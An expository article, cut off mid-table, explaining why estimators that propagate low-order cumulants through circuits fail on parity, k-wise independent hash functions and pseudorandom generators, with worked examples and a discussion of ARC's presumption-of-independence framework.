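# Parity, hash and pseudorandom functions that low-order cumulants cannot detect

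## What does an estimator built on low-order cumulants do?

Many questions about a computation are about an average, such as how often a circuit outputs 1 on random bits or how large a neural network's error is over some distribution of inputs. The usual way to find such an average is to run the computation many times. Other methods avoid these runs by starting from a few summary statistics of the inputs, such as means and covariances, and working out how each step of the computation changes them. These methods can be fast and accurate, but they fail on certain functions. Parity (whether a string of bits holds an odd or even number of 1s) and cryptographic hash functions depend on many variables jointly, in ways that can leave every small group of variables looking random.

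### The task and the sampling baseline

The estimator takes the complete definition of a function f, down to every gate or weight, and the distribution of its random input x. It estimates E[f(x)], the average of f(x) over that distribution. Computing the average exactly is usually infeasible, since even a function of 100 bits has 2^100 possible inputs.

Sampling, or Monte Carlo estimation, means drawing N random inputs, running f on each and averaging the outputs. The error of this average has variance Var(f(x))/N, so the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and one more correct decimal digit requires a hundred times as many runs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes sampling as the baseline to beat. If the output of a single run has variance around 1, a mean squared error of ε² takes about 1/ε²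 samples. Sampling is a strong baseline because it requires no insight into f, and a complicated f needs no more samples than a simple one with the same output variance.

Sampling works badly for rare events. Gabriel Wu (2025) notes in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* that n random runs reveal almost nothing about behaviour whose probability is well below 1/n. For neural networks, the hope is that the weights could be used to estimate the probability of failures too rare to turn up in testing. Such an estimate can be differentiable, so training could then reduce the estimated probability. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also hopes to use the reasoning behind an estimate to notice when a network gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason.

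### The presumption of independence

Without samples, one has to reason from the definition of f, which eventually involves guessing. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study one such guess, which is to estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] by default when one knows E[X] and E[Y] but has no information about how X and Y are related.

Their opening example comes from number theory. A random number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. The known corrections raise this by about 30%, so the crude guess is fairly close. But the same reasoning predicts just as many prime pairs (x, x + 1), which is absurd, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The presumption of independence is only a default, and we drop it when we notice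 a relation between the two events.

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this style of reasoning into an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess based on them. In ARC's toy example, the quantity is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, a sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that computes the digit for √101, which is 5, should raise the estimate to 90.5. A proof verifier gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, whereas a heuristic estimator always returns a number, which may become less accurate before further arguments improve it.

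For a circuit of logic gates, the simplest estimator of this kind assumes that every gate's inputs are independent. Each input bit is 1 with probability 1/2, an AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its two inputs, and the other gates have similar rules. Christiano and colleagues work through a small three-input circuit whose output is the XOR of two AND gates. (XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.) Each AND gate gets probability 3/8, so the final estimate is 30/64, but the true value is 16/64. The two AND gates share an input and so tend to be 1 together, which the estimator cannot represent. An obvious repair is to record which variables move together, and cumulants are a convenient way to do this.

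### Moments and cumulants

A moment is the average of a product of random variables, such as E[XY] or E[XYZ], and its order is the number of factors. Moments are an awkward way to measure dependence because high-order moments repeat information from low-order ones. For example, if X, Y and Z are independent and each has mean 10, then E[XYZ] is 1,000, which is just the product of their means.

A cumulant, written κ, is what remains of a moment after one removes everything that the lower orders account for. The definition goes through the partition formula: to get the moment of k variables, list every way of dividing the variables into groups, multiply the cumulants of the groups, and add up the results. The first three orders are

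- E[X] = κ(X)
- E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X,Y)
- E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X,Y)κ(Z) + κ(X,Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y,Z)κ(X) + κ(X,Y,Z)

Solving from the top down gives the cumulants themselves. The first is the mean. The second is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], the covariance. The third is

κ(X,Y,Z) = E[XYZ] − E[XY]E[Z] − E[XZ]E[Y] − E[YZ]E[X] + 2E[X]E[Y]E[Z].

A variable may appear more than once, so κ(X,X) is the variance of X. *A Combinatorial Interpretation of the Joint Cumulant* (Ahlbach, Usatine and Pippenger, 2012) defines the joint cumulant of every order by a direct formula, which is a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into groups. A division into b groups contributes the product of the groups' moments, multiplied by (−1)^(b−1)(b − 1)!.

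A cumulant is zero whenever its variables split into two groups that are independent of each other, and this is the property that matters most here. To check it by hand at order 3, suppose Z is independent of the pair (X, Y). Then E[XYZ] = E[XY]E[Z], which cancels the second term of the formula above. The next two terms each become −E[X]E[Y]E[Z], and the last term cancels them both.

The joint cumulant of Y₁, …, Yₖ is zero whenever the variables split into two independent groups. This follows from an equivalent definition, given for instance in *Computational barriers for permutation-based problems, and cumulants of weakly dependent random variables* (2025). The joint cumulant is the derivative of log E[exp(t₁Y₁ + … + tₖYₖ)] taken once in every tᵢ and evaluated where all the tᵢ are zero. If the two groups are independent, the expectation factors into a product, so its logarithm is a sum of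 two terms, each containing the t's of only one group. Differentiating once in every tᵢ therefore removes both terms.

Independence implies zero joint cumulants, which suggests presuming that any cumulant one has not computed is zero. At order 2 this gives the earlier guess, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], which is equivalent to κ(X,Y) = 0. At order 3 it gives a guess for E[XYZ] from the means and covariances alone. Christiano and colleagues describe n variables whose joint cumulant is zero as having no n-way interaction, and they offer this as a generalisation of independence for cases where one has partial information. For example, suppose four variables A, B, C and D have mean zero, Cov(A,B) = Cov(C,D) = 1, and the other covariances are zero. Presuming independence gives E[ABCD] = 0. Presuming only that the third- and fourth-order cumulants are zero gives E[ABCD] = 1, because the partition formula still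 contains the term κ(A,B)κ(C,D).

Stopping at order 2 amounts to treating the variables as jointly Gaussian, because all cumulants above order 2 are zero for jointly Gaussian variables. Christiano and colleagues give some support for this choice by noting that, among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the highest entropy and so assumes the least extra structure. They do not claim that the Gaussian is the right guess.

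### Passing the statistics through a circuit

Christiano and colleagues describe the method in detail for arithmetic circuits. Each node in a circuit holds a real number and is an input, a constant, or the sum or product of two earlier nodes. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians (mean 0, variance 1). The estimator goes through the nodes in order and computes statistics for each one from those already known.

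**Mean propagation** keeps only an estimated mean μ for each node. If node k combines nodes a and b, the rules are

- sum gate: μₖ = μₐ + μ_b
- product gate: μₖ = μₐμ_b

The sum rule introduces no error of its own, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. New errors arise only at product gates, where mean propagation multiplies the means as if the factors were independent. Suppose a circuit has a single product gate that computes z·z, where z is a standard Gaussian input. The two factors are the same variable, so they are not independent. Mean propagation gives 0 × 0 = 0, but the true mean of z² is 1.

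**Covariance propagation** also keeps an estimated covariance σ for each pair of nodes, including the variance σₖₖ of each node. With j standing for any earlier node, the rules for a sum gate are

- μₖ = μₐ + μ_b
- σⱼₖ = σⱼₐ + σⱼ_b
- σₖₖ = σₐₐ + 2σₐ_b + σ_b_b

and those for a product gate are

- μₖ = μₐμ_b + σₐ_b
- σⱼₖ = σⱼₐμ_b + σⱼ_bμₐ
- σₖₖ = σₐ_b² + 2σₐ_bμₐμ_b + σₐₐσ_b_b + σₐₐμ_b² + σ_b_bμₐ²

The rule for the mean of a product is now exact if the means and covariance used in it are correct. The assumption is now in the last two lines. The covariance of a product with a third node depends on how three variables interact, which means and covariances alone don't determine, so the rule treats the variables as jointly Gaussian.

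For the product z·z, both factors have mean 0 and their covariance is the variance of z, so the estimated mean is 0 + 1 = 1, which is correct. The estimated variance of z² is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, also correct. Squaring again gives an estimated mean for z⁴ of 1 × 1 + 2 = 3, which is correct too. The first wrong mean appears when another gate multiplies z⁴ by z². By the covariance rule, Cov(z⁴, z²) is estimated as 2 + 2 = 4, so the estimated mean of z⁶ is 3 × 1 + 4 = 7, while the true value is 15. The circuit is now multiplying copies of z², which is far from Gaussian, and the missing 8 is exactly the third-order cumulant κ(z², z², z²), which the Gaussian assumption sets to zero.

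**Cumulant propagation** extends the record to every cumulant up to some order K. For sum gates the update is again exact. Cumulants are linear in each argument, a property that *Cumulant expansion for counting Eulerian orientations* (2023) states in general form, so if Y stands for any list of other nodes, then

κ(xₐ + x_b, Y) = κ(xₐ, Y) + κ(x_b, Y).

For product gates the update is

κ(xₐx_b, Y) = κ(xₐ, x_b, Y) + the sum, over all ways of splitting Y into two lists S and T, of κ(xₐ, S)κ(x_b, T),

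where S or T may be empty. With Y empty this is the formula for the mean of a product. It is a special case of a rule by Leonov and Shiryaev for cumulants of products, which Ahlbach and colleagues prove by pairing off terms that cancel.

The rule is exact, but its first term has one more variable than the cumulant on the left. Updating the cumulants of order K therefore requires some of order K + 1, which in turn require some of order K + 2, and so on. The estimator avoids this by setting all cumulants above order K to zero. In the z⁶ example, the missing κ(z², z², z²) depends on κ(z, z, z², z²), which is of order 4. Tracking cumulants up to order 3 by this rule therefore still gives 7, while tracking them up to order 4 gives the correct 15.

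Christiano and colleagues say that on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation, and that higher orders kept improving the estimates. They report no experiments to support this, and they also say it is easy to construct circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than no estimate at all.

Covariance propagation, the case K = 2, has a clean interpretation, which Gabriel Wu works out for networks with ReLU units (units that replace negative values with zero). After each step, it replaces the resulting distribution with the closest Gaussian, the one with the same mean and covariance. Wu notes that cumulant propagation has no such interpretation when K exceeds 2. A theorem of probability says that only Gaussian and constant distributions have finitely many nonzero cumulants. So if an estimator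 keeps a nonzero third cumulant and sets all cumulants above some order to zero, no distribution has the resulting set of cumulants.

Assuming that unknown cumulants are zero can produce impossible estimates. Christiano and colleagues consider a variable X with mean 0, variance 1, fourth cumulant 100, and third and fifth cumulants of zero. If the sixth cumulant is also presumed to be zero, the estimated average of (100X − X³)² is below −8,000. The true sixth cumulant can't be zero, because a fourth cumulant that large forces the sixth to be large too. They regard the negative estimate as a serious defect, because a heuristic estimator should at least respect simple proofs, such as the proof that a square is never negative. Replacing negative estimates with zero would hide the problem and discard whatever information went into them.

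### Why the order has to stay small

The number of cumulants grows quickly with the order. A group of n variables has about nᵏ/k! different cumulants of order k when n is much larger than k. For n = 1,000, a modest width for a neural network layer, there are 1,000 means, 500,500 variances and covariances, about 167 million cumulants of order 3, about 42 billion of order 4 and about 3 × 10²³ of order 10.

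People who estimate cumulants from data face the same growth in computation. *Efficient Computation of Higher Order Cumulant Tensors* (2017) lists a range of applications that all stop at order 4, because high-order statistics require too much computation and have large errors. It also reports successful uses of order 6 in finding the directions of several signal sources. An estimator that computes cumulants from a circuit's definition avoids the statistical errors, which come from limited data, but still faces the growth in computation.

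For a fully connected network of width n, the running time of Wu and colleagues' basic algorithm grows as n^(K+1), although for wide networks they can reduce this by a factor of n when K is 3 or more. Running the network once takes about n² steps. Raising K by one in the basic algorithm multiplies its running time by n. Sampling could use that extra time to draw n times as many samples, which would cut its squared error by a factor of n, so an additional order of cumulants is worth including only if it improves the estimate by at least as much. Wu and colleagues test K from 1 to 4. An estimator can also track a short, hand-picked list of high-order cumulants with much less computation, but someone has to know which ones to pick.

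## Why does no low-order moment reveal a parity?

An estimator with truncation order K omits dependence that appears only in groups of more than K variables. The output of some functions depends entirely on one such group, and parity is the simplest of these functions. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for the usual 1, the parity of a set of bits is their product, which is +1 when the number of −1s is even and −1 when it is odd. Flipping any bit flips the parity, so someone who knows every bit except one, and has no idea about that one, has no idea about the parity either.

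### Every function is a sum of parities

Parities matter beyond their own case because they are the building blocks of all other functions of bits. The standard text on the subject, O’Donnell’s *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014), starts from the fact that every function f of n bits has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of parities, its Fourier expansion. For the majority of three bits, which is whichever of +1 and −1 occurs more often, the expansion is

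Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Any f has such an expansion. For each input a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 over all n bits equals 1 when x = a and 0 at every other input. Multiplying each product by f(a) and adding up over all 2ⁿ choices of a gives f. Because xᵢ² = 1, no squares or higher powers remain, so the result is a sum of products of distinct bits.

Let x_S be the product of the bits in a set S (1 if S is empty), and let f̂(S) be its coefficient in the Fourier expansion of f. The Fourier degree of f is the size of the largest S with a nonzero coefficient. The majority of three bits has degree 3. The parity of n bits has degree n, and its expansion has only one term.

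Suppose the inputs are uniform, meaning independent fair bits, and take two different sets S and T. In the product x_S·x_T, any bit in both sets appears squared and drops out. The bits in exactly one of the sets remain, and there is at least one because S and T differ. These bits are independent and have mean 0, so their product also has mean 0. Hence E[x_S·x_T] = 0, and distinct parities are uncorrelated. For example, the parity of 100 uniform bits is uncorrelated with each single bit and with every product of 2 to 99 of them.

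It follows that f̂(S) = E[f(x)·x_S], so each coefficient measures how strongly f correlates with one parity, and f̂(∅) is the mean of f. The squared coefficients also add up to E[f(x)²], which is 1 if f takes only the values +1 and −1. O'Donnell calls f̂(S)² the weight of f on S. Adding the weights of all sets of size k gives the weight at degree k, which shows how much of f the terms of that degree account for.

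### Majority and parity compared

Majority and parity both depend on every bit and treat all bits alike, but parity has all its weight at degree n, while majority has most of its weight at low degrees. For a large odd number of bits, 2/π of majority's weight, about 64%, is at degree 1, so a weighted sum of the separate bits explains that share of the variance of the vote. By O'Donnell's formulas, degree 3 adds about 10.6% and degree 5 about 4.8%, while even degrees add nothing. The weight above degree k is roughly 0.51/√k, so it takes all degrees up to about 26 to cover 90%.

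Most functions resemble neither of the two. If we choose each of the 2^100 values of a function of 100 bits by coin toss, each squared coefficient is 2^−100 on average. Most of the weight lies at degrees near 50, because most sets of input bits have about 50 members. The expected weight at degrees 1 to 4 is about 3 × 10^−24.

High degree does not by itself make an average hard to estimate. Whatever the distribution of the input bits, taking the average of the Fourier expansion term by term gives

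E[f(x)] = the sum over all sets S of f̂(S)·E[x_S].

Each term is a coefficient of the function times a moment of the inputs. If the bits are independent, every moment is a product of means, so the n means determine the average of every function, including parity. For example, the parity of 100 independent bits that each have mean 0.9 has mean 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, which mean propagation computes exactly. An estimate goes wrong only if f has a nonzero coefficient on some large set and the inputs have a moment on that set that does not follow from the lower-order moments.

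### Two distributions that first differ at order n

The simplest inputs with such a moment are bits conditioned on their parity. Compare two distributions over n bits:

- **Uniform:** all 2ⁿ strings are equally likely.
- **Even parity:** all strings with an even number of −1s are equally likely, and the others never occur.

A sample from the even-parity distribution consists of n − 1 fair coin tosses and a last bit equal to their product. The inputs and output of a circuit that computes the parity of n − 1 uniform bits therefore have exactly this joint distribution.

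**Any n − 1 of the bits are uniformly distributed.** For each pattern of values in n − 1 positions, exactly one value of the remaining bit makes the number of −1s even, so all 2^(n−1) patterns are equally likely. This holds for any choice of positions, even though the coin-tossing recipe singles out the last bit.

**Every cumulant of order below n is the same in both cases.** A cumulant of order m is a combination of moments of at most m distinct bits. When m is below n, those bits have the same joint distribution in both cases, so their moments and the cumulant agree.

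**For n ≥ 2, the joint cumulant of all n bits is 0 for uniform bits and 1 for even-parity bits.** Uniform bits are independent, so their joint cumulant is 0. For even parity, the partition formula expresses E[x₁x₂⋯xₙ] as the joint cumulant of all n bits plus products of cumulants of smaller groups. Each smaller group is uniformly distributed, so its cumulant is 0, because single bits have mean 0 and larger groups consist of independent bits. The joint cumulant of all n bits therefore equals E[x₁x₂⋯xₙ], which is 1 because the product is always +1.

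The expected parity is therefore 0 for uniform inputs and 1 for even-parity inputs. An estimator with K below n gets the same statistics in both cases, so it must return the same number. If it assumes the missing cumulant is zero, it returns 0, which is exact for uniform inputs and off by 1 for even-parity inputs.

Cryptography uses a closely related pair, with odd parity in place of the uniform distribution. Williamson (2026), in *Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability*, gives the even-parity and odd-parity distributions as an example of two distributions that agree on every group of n − 1 bits, although the parity of all n bits distinguishes them perfectly. To share a one-bit secret among n people, someone can let the secret determine which distribution to draw from, then give each person one bit of the draw. Any n − 1 people learn nothing about the secret by pooling their bits, but all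 n together can recover it.

Increasing K part of the way may not help much even when the information is hidden at a lower order than n. Williamson bounds how far two distributions can differ on larger groups of bits if they treat all positions alike and agree on every group of k bits. For 10,000 bits and k = 5,000, the bound implies that no test on 9,000 of the bits can tell them apart with an advantage above 10^−18. The symmetry is necessary, because *Approximate degree, secret sharing, and concentration phenomena* (2019) notes that for general pairs, agreement on all groups of k bits gives no protection against someone who looks at k + 1. For example, one distribution could be uniform, and the other uniform except that a particular set of k + 1 bits always has even parity.

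### How much other functions notice

The even-parity distribution gives each string x the probability (1 + x₁x₂⋯xₙ)/2ⁿ, since the numerator is 2 for allowed strings and 0 for the others. The average of any function f under this distribution is f̂(∅) + f̂(all n bits). The first term is the average over uniform bits, so the two averages differ only by the Fourier coefficient f̂(all n bits). This coefficient is zero if f has degree below n, so f then has the same average under both distributions.

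Majority on an odd number of bits has a nonzero coefficient on the full set, but it's small when n is large. For three bits it is −½, which is also the average vote under even parity, because one of the four allowed strings is all +1s and the other three have two −1s each. For 101 bits, O'Donnell's exact formula gives a coefficient of about 0.08. So switching from uniform to even-parity inputs changes the average vote of 101 bits from 0 to about 0.08, and the average parity from 0 to 1.

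Majority is not safe for every input distribution. Its 64% at degree 1 measures how well a weighted sum of the bits fits on average over uniform inputs, and another distribution can favour the inputs where the fit is poor. A guarantee for all distributions requires a good fit at every input. Suppose a polynomial of degree j stays within ε of f at every input. If two distributions agree on all groups of j bits, the polynomial has the same average under both, so their averages of f differ by at most 2ε. *Sharp indistinguishability bounds from non-uniform approximations* (2021) gives the converse, which follows from linear programming duality. If no polynomial of degree j stays within ε of f at every input, some pair of distributions agrees on all groups of j bits but has averages of f at least 2ε apart.

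No polynomial of degree below n approximates parity better than the constant 0, which is off by 1 everywhere. According to *Approximate degree, secret sharing, and concentration phenomena*, the majority of all n bits can also distinguish some pairs of distributions that agree on every group of up to a constant fraction of the bits.

### Four bits, by counting the −1s

One can check all of this by hand for n = 4. Let s be the number of −1s, so the parity is (−1)^s. If the bits are uniform, s is binomial. Under even parity, there is one string with s = 0, six with s = 2 and one with s = 4.

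| | Uniform | Even parity |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of s = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16, 1/16 | 1/8, 0, 6/8, 0, 1/8 |
| Mean of s | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of s | 1 | 1 |
| Third cumulant of s | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth cumulant of s | −0.5 | 1 |
| Expected parity, E[(−1)^s] | 0 | 1 |

The two distributions of s have the same first three cumulants, even though s is never odd under even parity. The fourth cumulant is the average of (s − 2)⁴ minus three times the squared variance, which is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 for uniform bits and 4 − 3 = 1 for even parity. The gap of 1.5 comes entirely from the joint cumulant of the four bits. Since s = (4 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2, that joint cumulant enters the fourth cumulant of s 24 times, once for each ordering of the bits, with a factor of 1/16 each time.

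### Parity as the fastest oscillation

The characteristic function of the count s shows more generally why low orders fail here. This function, E[e^(its)], where i is the square root of −1, is the average of a wave in s with frequency t. At t = π the wave is e^(iπs) = (−1)^s, so the expected parity is the characteristic function at π. The frequency π is the highest that a function of whole numbers can have, because the wave changes sign at every step.

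Cumulants describe the same function near t = 0. Its logarithm has the expansion

log E[e^(its)] = iκ₁t − κ₂t²/2 − iκ₃t³/6 + κ₄t⁴/24 + …,

where κₘ is the cumulant of s of order m. Keeping only the first few fixes the curve near zero and leaves its value at π to the terms that were dropped.

For four bits the curves have simple formulas. If the bits are uniform and s is their count of ones, with mean 2, the average of e^(it(s−2)) is cos⁴(t/2). Conditioning on even parity adds a copy of this curve shifted by π, which gives cos⁴(t/2) + sin⁴(t/2). The extra term is about t⁴/16 near zero, so it changes no cumulant below order 4, but it equals 1 at t = π. For 100 bits the extra term is sin^100(t/2), which is about 10^−32 at t = 1 and still 1 at t = π.

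How much this matters depends on the frequency of the function being averaged. If we use only the mean and variance of s, which amounts to treating s as Gaussian, we estimate the average of cos(t(s − 2)) as e^(−t²/2). At the low frequency t = 0.5, the estimate is 0.882, and the true values are 0.881 for uniform bits and 0.885 for even parity. At t = π, the estimate is 0.007, but the true values are 0 for uniform bits and 1 for even parity.

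Adding more terms to the series does not reliably fix the estimates. Including the fourth cumulant improves both estimates at t = π, to 0.001 for uniform bits and 0.42 for even parity. Including the sixth as well (the fifth is zero) changes the even-parity estimate to about 55 million. For even parity, the series for the logarithm converges only up to about t = 1.8, well short of π.

The first four cumulants nevertheless contain the exact answer, because s only takes the values 0 to 4. On those five values,

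(−1)^s = 1 − (8/3)(s − 2)² + (2/3)(s − 2)⁴.

The average is 1 − 8/3 + (2/3)·2.5 = 0 for uniform bits and 1 − 8/3 + (2/3)·4 = 1 for even parity. With n bits, the corresponding polynomial has degree n. No polynomial of lower degree works, because (−1)^s changes sign n times as s goes from 0 to n.

### The price of going up to order n

For 100 bits, there are 100 joint cumulants of distinct bits at order 1, 4,950 at order 2, 161,700 at order 3 and 3,921,225 at order 4. Each of these cumulants, about 4.09 million in total, has the same value for uniform and even-parity inputs. The same is true of all the joint cumulants of distinct bits up to order 99, which total about 1.27 × 10^30.

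Cumulants up to order n always suffice. The joint cumulants of all sets of distinct bits determine every moment E[x_S], and these moments determine the average of any function through its Fourier expansion. But there are 2ⁿ − 1 of these cumulants, almost as many as there are possible inputs, so for a general function of bits this takes no less computation than evaluating f at every input and taking the weighted average. A parity of only some of the bits can also require a lot of computation. If some unknown 10 of the 100 bits always have even parity, an estimator that tracks every cumulant must go up to order 10, where there are about 17 trillion groups of ten bits.

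Sampling can easily detect parity in the same example. Under even parity, every random input has parity +1. If the inputs were uniform, the chance of twenty +1s in a row would be about one in a million, so twenty runs are enough to tell the two cases apart with near certainty. The same number suffices for 4 bits or 100.

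## How do hash functions and pseudorandom generators hide from low-order statistics?

The even-parity distribution hides one relation, which involves all n bits. Hash functions and pseudorandom generators, which programs use to turn a short random seed into many random-looking values, create many such relations. The simplest designs guarantee k-wise independence, meaning that any k of the values are jointly independent, though larger groups may not be. From here on, the term also requires each value to be uniform, as is usual in computer science. Even-parity bits, for example, are (n − 1)-wise independent. An estimator whose truncation order K is at most k gets the same statistics for k-wise independent values as for fully independent ones.

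### Random polynomials

A hash function assigns each key a value in a fixed range, for example a slot in a table to each user name. Algorithms that use hashing are easiest to analyse if the function is completely random, but storing such a function takes a table with one entry for every possible key. A k-wise independent family needs far less storage. *Simple Tabulation, Fast Expanders, Double Tabulation, and High Independence* explains that such a family lets people replace the assumption of true randomness with functions they can implement and still prove things about.

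The standard construction takes a prime p at least as large as the number of keys, draws k coefficients uniformly from 0 to p − 1, and sets

h(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ mod p.

Two different polynomials of degree at most k − 1 can agree on at most k − 1 keys, modulo a prime just as over the real numbers. So for any k different keys, no two choices of coefficients give the same k values. There are pᵏ choices of coefficients and pᵏ possible lists of values, so each list comes from exactly one choice, and the k values are uniform and independent. But those k values also determine the polynomial, and with it the hash of every other key.

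With a million keys and k = 4, the coefficients take about 80 random bits, while a completely random function with the same range takes about 20 million.

The idea is older than its use in hashing. *Dependent random variables with independent subsets II* credits S. N. Bernstein with the first example of variables that are pairwise but not jointly independent: two fair bits and a third determined by their parity. *On a Set of Almost Deterministic k-Independent Random Variables* (Joffe, 1974) generalised this to larger sets in which any two variables determine all the others.

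Wegman and Carter's *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981) applied random hash functions to checking that a message is genuine. The sender and receiver share a secret function h, and the sender attaches a tag computed from h(message). If h comes from a pairwise independent family, someone who intercepts one message and its hash value learns nothing about the hash value of any other message. If h is a polynomial of degree 1, however, two messages and their hash values determine h, so the sender masks each hash value with fresh secret bits.

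### A line modulo 5

The smallest interesting case is h(x) = ax + b mod 5, with a and b uniform on 0 to 4. There are 25 such functions. The values of h(0) and h(1) are b and a + b, and each of the 25 possible pairs of values comes from exactly one choice of a and b. The same is true of any other two keys. But

h(0) − 2h(1) + h(2) = b − 2(a + b) + (2a + b) = 0 mod 5

whatever a and b are. If a = 3 and b = 4, for example, the three values are 4, 2 and 0. Three independent uniform values would satisfy this relation only one time in five.

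No statistic of two values can detect the relation, but a third-order moment detects it perfectly. The moment uses the complex number ωᵛ in place of each value v, where ω = e^(2πi/5) is a fifth root of 1. The moment E[ω^h(0) · ω^(−2h(1)) · ω^h(2)] is 1 for the hash function and 0 for independent values. This is the counterpart of parity for arithmetic modulo 5.

A circuit is more likely to hold ordinary bits, such as "h(x) is 0". For x = 0, 1 and 2, each bit equals 1 with probability 1/5, and any two are independent. All three equal 1 only if a = b = 0, which has probability 1/25, whereas the probability would be 1/125 if the three were independent. Their joint cumulant is therefore 1/25 − 1/125 = 4/125.

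The order at which a relation appears can depend on how the circuit represents the values. If an estimator tracks the numbers 0 to 4 themselves, the cumulant κ(h(0), h(1), h(2)) is 0 despite the relation, because replacing every value v by 4 − v leaves the distribution unchanged but reverses the cumulant's sign. The relation first appears at order 4, in cumulants with a repeated variable such as κ(h(0), h(0), h(1), h(2)), which is 1.2.

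### Spreading the dependence thinly

Any k values of a polynomial hash function are independent, but together they determine every other value. Another way to save random bits is to allow slight dependence in groups of every size. Naor and Naor, in *Small-bias probability spaces*, start from the fact that bits are uniform and independent exactly when the parity of every nonempty set of them has mean 0. They relax this condition and call n bits ε-biased if each of those means lies between −ε and ε. Generating such bits takes only O(log n + log(1/ε)) random bits, so if ε shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n, the number of possible strings is polynomial in n.

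One of Naor and Naor's applications of small-bias bits is checking whether a matrix C is the product of A and B without multiplying A by B. The check multiplies both sides of AB = C by the same random vector, which takes about n² steps for n × n matrices. With 0/1 entries and arithmetic modulo 2, an incorrect C goes undetected only if certain parities of the vector's entries are all even. This is nearly as unlikely with small-bias bits as with independent bits, and Naor and Naor reduce the randomness needed from O(n) bits to O(log n).

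Small groups of ε-biased bits are nearly uniform. Naor and Naor show that for any k of the bits, the absolute deviations from the uniform probabilities add up to at most 2^(k/2)·ε, which is about 0.001 for 20 bits when ε = 10⁻⁶. If only groups of k bits need to be nearly uniform, Alon, Goldreich and colleagues (2002) give simple constructions with a seed of about 2(log log n + k/2 + log k + log(1/ε)) bits, where ε is now the permitted deviation from uniform on any k bits. For a million bits, k = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the seed is roughly 65 random bits, compared with 200 for a polynomial with ten coefficients.

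When a low-order estimator of E[f(x)] treats ε-biased bits as independent, the Fourier coefficients of f bound its error. E[f(x)] is the sum of f̂(S)·E[x_S] over all sets S, so replacing uniform bits with ε-biased ones changes it by at most ε times the sum of |f̂(S)| over the nonempty sets. This bound is ε for a parity of any size. It is also at most ε for the AND of any number of bits, because a 0/1-valued AND of n bits has 2ⁿ coefficients of size 2⁻ⁿ.

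Other functions have a much larger sum. One example is the function that outputs 1 exactly on the strings that the generator can produce. If those strings are a tiny fraction of the total, the function's average is close to 0 for uniform bits, but it is 1 for the generator's output. This difference comes from a huge number of parities with tiny biases, so adding a few well-chosen high-order cumulants, which is enough for a parity, would do almost nothing.

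### Hiding from every efficient test

Cryptographers require a stronger property than either of these. No efficient algorithm should be able to tell a generator's output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. The line modulo 5 fails because h(0) − 2h(1) + h(2) is always 0 modulo 5, and a random polynomial of higher degree fails a similar test. A small-bias generator that can produce only polynomially many strings also fails, because an efficient algorithm can list them all.

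Computing the parity of a chosen set of bits is an efficient test, so the output of a secure generator must have almost no bias on any parity that an efficient algorithm could pick out, whatever its order. The output is still far from random. For example, a generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to 256 bits can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings. Someone with unlimited time could recognise the output by trying every seed, but no efficient method is known for well-designed generators.

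The results on polynomial hashing and small-bias bits are theorems, but the security of a cryptographic generator depends on unproved assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. Proving a generator secure without such assumptions would also prove that P differs from NP, the central open problem of complexity theory.

### The SHA-256 estimate

SHA-256 is a widely used cryptographic hash function with a 256-bit output. Christiano and colleagues use it as an example of reasoning by the presumption of independence. They ask for the probability that at least one 256-bit input has an output of all zeros, and reach an answer by presuming independence three times:

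- If the inputs to every operation in the circuit are independent, essentially every intermediate value is uniform, and each output bit is 0 with probability 1/2.
- If the 256 output bits are independent of each other, a given input has an all-zero output with probability 2^−256.
- If the outputs for different inputs are independent, the probability that at least one of the 2^256 inputs works is 1 − (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256), which is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

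SHA-256 is a fixed function, so such an input either exists or does not, and the 63% is a best guess made without knowing which. The assumptions are not literally true either, since the 256 input bits determine every other bit in the circuit. The guess is reasonable because nobody knows of a relation that would change it. If someone proved that SHA-256 never gives two different 256-bit inputs the same output, every output would occur, and the estimate would rise from 63% to 100%.

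The line modulo 5 shows how inaccurate the third assumption can be when there is such a relation. Let N be the number of keys from 0 to 4 that hash to 0. In 20 of the 25 functions, a is not 0 and N is 1. In the other five, a is 0 and every key hashes to b, so N is 5 if b = 0 and 0 otherwise. The probability that at least one key hashes to 0 is therefore 21/25 = 0.84, whereas presuming independence gives 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 0.67. As the prime grows, the true probability approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the same 63% as for SHA-256.

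Pairwise independence guarantees the mean and variance of N, which are 1 and 0.8 for both the line and independent values. It also limits how much the two probabilities can differ.

### Sandwiching polynomials

Suppose an estimator uses only the fact that the five values are pairwise independent. Each key hashes to 0 with probability 1/5, and both keys in any pair hash to 0 with probability 1/25, so E[N] = 1 and E[N(N − 1)] = 20/25 = 0.8. Take two quadratic polynomials in N, one never above and the other never below the function that equals 1 when N ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise.

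| N | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N − N(N − 1)/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
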